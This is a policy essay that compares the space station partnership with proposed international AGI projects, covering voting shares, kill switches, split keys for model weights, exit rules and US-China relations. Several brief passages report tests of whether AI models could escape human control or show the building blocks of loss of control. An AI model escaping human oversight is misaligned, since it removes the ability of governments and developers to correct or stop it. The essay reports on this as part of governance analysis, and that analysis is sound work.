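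One proposed model for a shared AI project is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes were based on telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5 percent, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia.

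Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes an AGI treaty that would be interim, as Intelsat's first agreements were. America's allies accepted American control of Intelsat, the international satellite network, on the promise of a later renegotiation. The network covered the world by 1969, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent. Members of the AGI project would have to agree on definitive terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

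Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their role in making chips. Taiwan, also essential to chip-making, would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy equity.

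Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> (a thousand trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Non-members that kept to this limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the models. Members would cut all other countries out of trade in AI.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that kept to the limit, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company that develops the AI, setting the principles it must follow, and deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the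 consent of at least five of the other eight for these, and no decision could pass without its support.

The draft treaty is weaker than the plan it is meant to carry out. It keeps the two-thirds vote but drops the requirement for the founders' consent. It also gives companies no votes for the equity they buy. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the remaining votes counted, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, enough to take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

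Besides voting rules, the plan includes technical safeguards meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founders' countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

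These measures would give every founder some of the power that Russia has on the station, where NASA's chair can order a reboost but Russia has to fire Zvezda's engines. Europe and Japan never had that kind of power. The plan leaves open whether one leader could use the kill switch alone. If one leader could, New Zealand could halt the project over any disagreement.

### Shares in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) prefers company law to a new treaty. People, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AI companies, which could be American. Rival states could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 percent each. The US government would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom argues that this would be quicker to set up than an Intelsat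 for AGI and would need less public money, because the companies and the property laws already exist.

Foreign shareholders might have little say, however. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with one, ten or a thousand votes each, and only the one-vote shares would be open to everyone. If 1 percent of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, a country that bought 20 percent of the company in one-vote shares would have 1.8 percent of the votes. Bostrom thinks its share of the profits might make a rival country less desperate to race, but not enough to make it give up its own programme.

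Bostrom also gives a more precise design for the kill switch. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. The members could set the required number of messages so that no country could stop the company alone, but any two thirds of them could.

### A partnership of allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The closest model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost and received different levels of access. The US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, because any voting system would risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. The allies would rely on their freedom to withdraw for protection.

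That freedom matters because of what the allies supply. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to chip factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Britain and Canada have researchers, while Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful cheap power. Belfield thinks these countries could start a project without the United States, though they would much prefer to join an American one.

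NASA designed its station to work without the European and Japanese laboratories. In AI, the United States already depends on some of its allies, so their position is closer to Russia's on the station than to Europe's. These allies would benefit from negotiating early, because their leverage will shrink if the United States builds its own supply chain or stockpiles enough chips.

The partnership would start with a pilot, in which the members jointly buy the next generation of chips and train one frontier model. If it went well, they would decide whether to pay for a larger cluster, and would make the same decision every year or two. Companies would join as the partnership received priority access to the best chips. China could not join because of the risk of espionage, but it might inspect the project under an arms control agreement.

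### A joint laboratory with China

Belfield calls an American project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), a commentary on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for such a project. The laboratory might merge the staff and knowledge of OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek under the name OpenSeek. Both governments would fund the laboratory, which would build one base model and tune a version for each country. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

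Goldstein and Salib start from the fact that copying a model costs almost nothing. If the leader always shared its best model, neither side could gain a decisive military advantage. But neither would trust the other not to keep a better model secret, so the two sides would build the best one together. The same distrust would remain, because either government could still run a better laboratory in secret. Such a laboratory would need a great deal of compute, which might reveal it, but Goldstein and Salib propose no inspections. They also set no rules for voting in the project or leaving it.

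Official cooperation is far from a shared project. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a Chinese state media report, notes that the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems shortly before a conference in China that November. China is also building its own institutions. In July it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*.

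### The designs side by side

| | Space station, 1998 | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | Allied partnership | Joint US–Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The US manages and coordinates | The US, with 52 percent of votes; a company builds the AI | Company boards, under the host country's rules | The US government | Both governments |
| How votes work | Consensus; NASA's chair settles most deadlocks | Simple majority; for major decisions, two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Shareholders vote, and some shares count for more | None; the US consults | No rule |
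| What partners bring | Modules, crew and cargo ships, robotics | Money, goods or services | Money; some countries host data centres | Chips, lithography machines, power, talent, money | Researchers, compute, money |
| Trial stages | Missions to Mir, after Russia had accepted | None, but the first treaty is temporary | None | A pilot, then a fresh decision for each cluster | None |
| Exit terms | A year's notice; duties on data continue | No rule | Sell the shares | Free to withdraw, on terms still to be agreed | No rule |

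The AI plans give the least detail on how a country would leave. Two have no rule for it, and Belfield relies on the right to leave without explaining what happens to the hardware, the models or the departing country's investment.

### Power in exchange for computing time

The station's partners earn power and crew time by contributing hardware, and the members of an AI project could earn computing time in a similar way. Forethought's draft treaty already lets members contribute goods and services instead of money.

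A member could contribute electricity. Belfield expects that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If the project spends $250 billion and the equipment lasts five years, that is $50 billion a year. Electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would add about $2.2 billion a year. If the member provided 1 of the 5 gigawatts free of charge, its contribution would be worth $438 million a year.

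Just as the station's partners first set aside resources for upkeep, the members would first set aside computing time for training and safety testing, since a frontier training run can occupy much of a cluster for months. If this took half, the members would divide the other half, equivalent to 2.5 gigawatts of running chips, and use it to run the finished models.

| How the members value the power | Share | Computing the member can use |
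|---|---|---|
| By its part of the yearly cost | 0.8 percent | 21 megawatts |
| By the part of the data centre that would stand idle without it | 20 percent | 500 megawatts |
| A compromise between the two | 4 percent | 100 megawatts |

The member would get a share near the bottom of this range if the project could easily buy the power elsewhere. If the chips would otherwise wait years for a grid connection, the member could ask for much more. The station partners settled their shares through similar bargaining.

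With 4 percent, the member could run the models for its own hospitals and universities, or trade some of the time for something it needed more. Under the station's rules, it would also owe 4 percent of the common running costs, which it could cover by supplying more electricity.

Chip-making machines would be harder to barter because they belong to ASML, not to the Dutch government. The government could buy some and hand them to the project, as ESA paid Airbus for the aircraft it gave NASA. It could also contribute things it controls, such as export licences. These have no obvious price, so the treaty would need to tie the Dutch share to something the members can count, such as the number of machines ASML delivers and keeps in service each year.

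The treaty would also have to deal with growth. The allies' shares of Space Station Freedom lost value as NASA shrank the design, while an AI project would probably keep getting bigger. A gigawatt that supplies a fifth of the first cluster's power might supply only a fiftieth of a later one's. The fairest rule would give the member 4 percent of the cluster it helped to power for as long as that cluster ran, and let it negotiate a new share of the next one. This would leave the member with a fixed share of ageing machines, so it should also have a guaranteed right to take part in the next cluster.

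### Station rules that an AI treaty could borrow

Changing a station partner's agreed share requires that partner's written consent. The draft AGI treaty has no such protection, and a two-thirds vote could amend any part of it. To match the station, it would need a clause stating that no vote can cut a member's computing time or access to the models without its agreement.

The station's partners can also keep a disputed ruling from applying to their own hardware. A similar rule in an AI project would let a member refuse to host a particular training run in the data centres on its territory. The treaty would have to make clear that the member could stop the work but not take over the machines or use them for its own project.

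Station partners share the data they need to connect their modules safely, but not the designs. The AI equivalent would be to let members use a model over a secure connection without holding a complete copy of its weights. Goldstein and Salib want the opposite because they regard leaks between American and Chinese researchers as a benefit, so their proposed laboratory could borrow very little from the station on this point.

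Unlike the Mir missions, Belfield's pilot comes early enough for the host to refuse a partner afterwards. But it has no test for success, and the members should agree on one before they buy the chips. Brundage proposes that countries and companies first build secure chips and data centres together, then agree on a safety plan, and only then pool their work on making AI more capable. This order would also help, because they would learn whether their partners kept their promises before sharing the most dangerous part.

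The United States' allies in the station had no remedy when it dropped hardware it had agreed to supply. An AI treaty based on equity could reduce a country's votes when it failed to pay. The United States would probably resist this, because with 52 percent of the votes it would lose its majority if it paid about 8 percent less than it owed.

Splitting a model's weights among the members would make exit rules urgent, because six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock it. If three left and took their parts with them, the remaining six would have to be unanimous every time, and if a fourth did the same, nobody could unlock the model again. The treaty would therefore have to oblige a departing member to surrender its part, much as Canada, if it left the station, would have to hand over what the Americans need to operate its robotic arm. It would also have to set out what happens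 to data centres in the departing country and how much the project pays for them.

The 1998 agreement leaves the station's partners free to pursue other projects in space. Intelsat for AGI could not copy that rule, because its purpose is to be the only project training the most powerful models. Its treaty would have to specify whether the limit on training still applied to a country that had left. If the limit lapsed, any threat to leave would also be a threat to start a race. If it still applied, a country that left would lose its say in the project and still be unable to build a rival. Governments would be wary of joining on those terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single signatory.

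## Where the comparison with AI fails

The argument for treating the station as a model for AI is that the United States opened its space project to a former rival, and the two countries have kept it running for 26 years, even while the United States was arming Ukraine against a Russian invasion. By this reasoning, a country that leads in AI could open its project to a rival too. A reader commenting on the economist Stephen Roach's newsletter said that Roach hopes for a shared "space station model" between the United States and China, but the reader thought two rival blocs more likely.

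The conclusion follows only if a shared AI project would have the features that let the station work. There were at least seven:

1. No partner could carry off what another had built.
2. Sharing the station gave nobody much military power.
3. Russia was poor, politically friendly and owned skills that the United States lacked.
4. Everyone stayed free to build another station.
5. The partners could take years to agree on terms.
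6. Governments owned the station, and it earned little.
7. When a partner failed, the others lost time and money.

All of these were broadly true of the station, and all are false or doubtful for frontier AI.

### Modules stay put, but models can be copied

If Russia had left the station in 2022, it could not have taken any American hardware, and both sides would have ended up with less than they had.

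A partner that had copied an AI model's weights would lose much less by leaving than a partner that left the station. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The other partners would still have the model and might not notice the copying. Researchers who had worked on the project would also take home what they had learned about training such models. The station's data rules continue to bind a partner that leaves, but they protect hardware designs, and someone with every drawing of the Destiny laboratory would still have had to build and launch it.

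Even a partner that could use the model but didn't have its weights might learn a lot from it. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). One way to extract capabilities is to ask a model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers.

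Forethought's plan to split control of the weights among nine founders is the most promising answer. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it. The key is the point where a degree-five polynomial curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve, and so the key, while five points are consistent with every possible key. No founder could then unlock the model alone, which would bring back some of the dependence that kept Russia on the station.

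However, this protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, chips have to use the decrypted weights, and the government that controls the building could try to read them there. Some chips decrypt data only inside the processor, but it is uncertain whether they would withstand a state that had physical possession of them. Forethought proposes its scheme only if it is technically feasible, and it lists harder information security among the drawbacks of including more countries in the project.

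The other answer is to build the partnership around chips instead of models. Chips stay in data centres, wear out, and come from a handful of companies, so they are much more like station modules. A country that left with a copied model would still need chips to run it at scale and to train a successor. This leverage weakens if the country can make its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China is allowed to buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of them as it tried to build its own, and that its chip industry was probably many years behind. So the United States may keep this leverage for some years.

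Copied models also go out of date, whereas the station still needs Russia's Zvezda module after 26 years. As long as people do most AI research, this limits the damage from a partner leaving with a copy. But if the copied model can do much of the work of building the next one, that partner might keep up for a long time.

### Military power

The Pentagon wanted little from the station, but frontier AI has many military uses, and the same model can serve an army and a hospital. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a company repair its programs or help an attacker break into them. Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reduced the cyber abilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sharing the best models would therefore strengthen a partner in ways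 that a seat on the station never did.

The station's rule on peaceful purposes would not be much help to a shared AI project, because it lets each partner judge what happens in its own modules, and a general-purpose model can't be divided that way. The project could instead keep the weights itself and record what each member asked the model to do. This limited access would work for civilian uses such as weather forecasts or drug research. But no defence ministry would send its real questions through a system where a rival could read them, so members would want separate models for military work, and the military race would continue as before.

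Rivals have nevertheless cooperated on the technology for checking each other's weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested seismic methods of monitoring a 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses this example to argue that countries could develop tools for verifying AI together, since they all gain if everyone adopts the same ones.

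*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a larger project of this kind, devoted to safety research. It would have its own compute and get access to leading models through agreements with their developers. Experts from many countries would work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. This avoids most of the military problem, although not all, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably would also be useful in a weapon. But the members would still build their models separately, so they would share much less than the station's partners did.

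### Russia in 1993 and China in 2026

The United States invited Russia at an unusually good moment, when Russia had experience that NASA lacked but could not afford to use it, and the Russian government wanted closer ties with the West. China's position is different in almost every respect.

| | Russia, 1992–1993 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own programme | Mir in orbit, without the money to replace it | Strong models, some of them in use at American companies |
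| What Washington wanted | Living quarters, lifeboats, fuel and crew time; rocket engineers kept at home | Information about China's AI, and help in avoiding accidents |
| First joint step | An exchange of crew members | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| American trade policy | Access to the satellite launch market | Tighter limits on advanced chips |

Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. In May, in Beijing, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials thought such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to talk to a competitor, but not to build anything with one. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended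 "AI safety in parallel", an approach it called modest but vital.

The September summit between the US and China in Washington ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident channel beforehand, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. The White House then announced an AI dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. The White House said both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text quoted by ChinaTechNews calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

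On 16 November, the day Trump left for the next summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the new rule requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in certain countries. Those countries include China and Russia. Russian cosmonauts were living with American astronauts on the station at the time.

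Three days later, in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account included one line on the AI talks. Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

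Rivals take measures like these to avoid an accident, and Berkowitz notes that some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". In 1992 and 1993 the United States and Russia went from a crew exchange to an invitation to join the station in less than 18 months, but both governments wanted to go further. In 2026 Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in a September essay that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry answered by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In 1993 Washington also wanted concessions from Moscow, on missile technology, but it offered money, trade and a large part in the station in return.

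There is better evidence that China takes the risks seriously. An analysis that Thorbecke cites found that developers had published safety reports for only about 31 (3.6 percent) of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Since then, however, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests, and DeepSeek has paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Chinese officials plan a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a policy framework from September lists loss of control among the risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers.

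Even so, some people in China suspect that these dangers are more pressing for the Americans. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter them. A country that thinks it is too far behind to face these dangers has less reason to accept limits.

The partnership survived the invasion of Ukraine, as supporters of the station model can point out, but by 2022 the partners had depended on each other for more than two decades. They agreed to that dependence when relations were good, and agreeing to it in 2022 would have been much harder. A friendly period seems to be necessary at the start. Forethought wants detailed plans for a project ready in case political opinion changes suddenly, which is sensible because the opening to Russia also came quickly.

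Smaller-scale cooperation does not need a period of friendly relations. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety in China without trusting China or sharing frontier models with it.

### Stopping everyone else

China built Tiangong outside the partnership, and the International Space Station was no less safe or useful as a result. Forethought's AI project needs its ban on outside training partly so that it has time to slow down at dangerous moments. A rival that kept training would take that time away.

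Such a project needs inspections, penalties and a way of dealing with countries that never joined, and the station offers no precedent for these. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. It compares the halt to alliances between enemies who faced a greater threat. The Soviet Union and the Western powers fought Germany together, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against Islamic State in Iraq.

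These alliances show that rivals can cooperate closely without liking each other, but in each case an enemy army was already in the field. The institute concedes that people may object that the threat from AI is not clear or external, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat. It expects the danger to become clearer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes a similar objection to modelling AI governance on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is that governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

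Suppose two countries are both holding back under an agreement, and one considers breaking it. Let *G* be what that country would gain by getting ahead, *L* what it would lose in a catastrophe, and *p* the additional risk of catastrophe from breaking the agreement. It does better to hold back if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If a government thinks it would lose 20 times as much in a catastrophe as it could gain by getting ahead, it should hold back when the additional risk exceeds 5 percentage points.

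Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if they are right about the risks, an agreement could fail if either government put the risk, *p*, at 1 percent, or suspected that the other did. A country that expects its rival to race anyway has much less to gain from holding back.

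The station provides one small precedent for restraint outside the shared project, Russia's 1993 promise to limit missile exports. But that promise covered one kind of export, and asking a country to give up its own frontier AI would be a far larger demand.

Bostrom's plan for shares in AI companies and Belfield's partnership of allies avoid the problem because, like the station, they would work without a ban on outside projects, but they would also do less to slow a race.

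### Four years to sign, seven to move in

After inviting Russia, the partners took about four years to sign the new agreement and seven to send the first crew. An AI project that began in December 2026 on the same timetable would have a treaty in early 2031 and start work in late 2033. By then the models the negotiators had in mind would be long out of date. Critics of an atomic energy agency for AI also object that AI develops faster than institutions can respond.

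The station's timetable makes the partnership look slower than it was. A cosmonaut flew on the shuttle before formal treaty talks had begun, and the first resident crew moved in under an interim arrangement. The partners spent most of the seven years building hardware and waiting for Zvezda, the Russian service module, whereas an AI project could start with data centres that already exist.

So an AI partnership could follow the same order and move faster, with a short interim agreement first and the full treaty later. The larger difficulty is writing terms that will last. The station agreement listed each partner's hardware in an annex that stayed largely valid for decades, but an AI treaty that named particular models or chips would soon be useless. It would need rules that someone can adjust without a new treaty. Forethought's draft, for example, would let the project itself raise or lower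 its limit on training as algorithms become more efficient.

Adjustable rules are risky for the smaller members, because whoever can change the limits can change the terms those members agreed to. The station's partners could accept slow procedures partly because nothing urgent depended on them. An AI project would have to decide quickly and still protect its weaker members, so it would need to let a vote change the technical limits but not any member's rights.

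### Revenue and private owners

Congress could promise the allies a place on the station because the government owned the American modules, with Boeing and the other companies as contractors. The leading AI models belong to companies that sell access to them, so the US government cannot simply offer another country a share. It would have to buy the technology, pass a law or persuade the owners. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their models in China, and both say the United States needs to protect its lead.

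The cost of training AI makes a government takeover harder. Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, ten times Koptev's figure for the whole station. It doubts that governments could easily put that much money into one project.

Members of an AI project could also quarrel over revenue, whereas the station had no profits to divide. The project might earn a great deal, and its members would have to decide who received the money, which companies could sell the models, and whether a member that contributed electricity should earn as much as one that contributed cash.

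An AI project that paid for much of its own work would depend less on annual budgets, which nearly ended the station in 1993. Intelsat, which sold communications services, is a better model than the station, and so is an ordinary company with shareholders. Forethought's plan combines the two. The project would hire one or more private companies to develop the AI and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The companies would gain resources and the governments would gain some control. It is less clear why a company that was already ahead, and could raise its own money, would accept.

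### When a partner fails

Zvezda's late arrival was expensive, but NASA and its partners bore the cost, and the project recovered. NASA could also plan to repair some of the module's known defects in orbit.

The failure of an AI safeguard might be impossible to undo. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has leaked or its developer has published its weights. Many of the people harmed could live in countries that had no part in the project. Thorbecke reports that a safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading models with published weights and found in them the basic building blocks of a loss of human control.

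Sharing could multiply this risk. If each holder of a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance each year of letting it escape or misusing it, the chance that at least one of nine independent holders fails in a given year is 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17 percent. Nine countries building separate models of the same kind would run a similar risk, so the danger comes from the number of copies and not from the partnership. A project that replaced several national efforts and kept its model in a few well-guarded places would lower the risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that safety and security may be easier to ensure if much of frontier development happens in one international institution.

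The danger of AI also gives partners a motive to cooperate that the space station did not. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, has said that AI systems that can improve themselves will require international cooperation to make every country safe.

The station's safety rules would still be a poor guide for an AI project. Each partner certifies its own segment, and when NASA and Roscosmos disagreed about the repair of Zvezda, NASA could send its crew to shelter in a docked Dragon. Members of an AI project who disagreed about whether a model was safe would have no similar way to protect themselves.

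The project would therefore need joint certification, with each model kept off until the members agreed it was safe. It would also have to narrow the station rule that lets a partner exempt its own elements from a disputed decision, so that a member could refuse to run a model but could not refuse to stop one.

### Which differences are fatal

The comparison fails if a shared AI project lacks the mutual dependence that held the station partnership together and no treaty clause could create it. Whether the comparison fails therefore depends heavily on who the partners are.

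| Difference from the station | With allies | With China |
|---|---|---|
| Models can be copied | Changes the terms: use without weights, and split keys if they work | Fatal if China would hold the weights or help to train the model |
| AI has military value | Changes the terms: separate military models | Fatal to building frontier models together |
| The partner's position | Close to Russia's in 1993, where an ally supplies essential chips or machines | Fatal for now |
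| Outside work must stop | Fatal if the project is meant to be the only one | The same |
| AI moves faster | Changes the terms: an interim agreement and adjustable limits | The same |
| Companies own the models | Changes the terms: contracts or shares | The same, with less consent from the companies |
| Failure could harm everyone | Changes the terms: joint certification | The same, but much harder to agree |

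Ease of copying and military value are the differences that most damage the original argument, because they reinforce each other. If models were easy to copy but harmless, the other partners would lose little when one left with a copy. If models were powerful but as hard to move as Zvezda, the partners could share them by controlling the building. Because models are both powerful and easy to copy, a rival could gain most of what it wanted as soon as it received the weights, and would then have little reason to stay. Goldstein and Salib accept this and would let both sides have everything, but that removes the mutual dependence the station relied on.

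The objection about China's position is less permanent, because it rests on the politics and chip trade of 2026. Either could change within a few years, as relations between Washington and Moscow did around 1991. But model weights would be just as easy to copy if US-China relations improved, so the two countries would still do better to start with shared tests and verification tools. They would do better to leave the weights out until split keys or secure chips had been shown to withstand a determined government.
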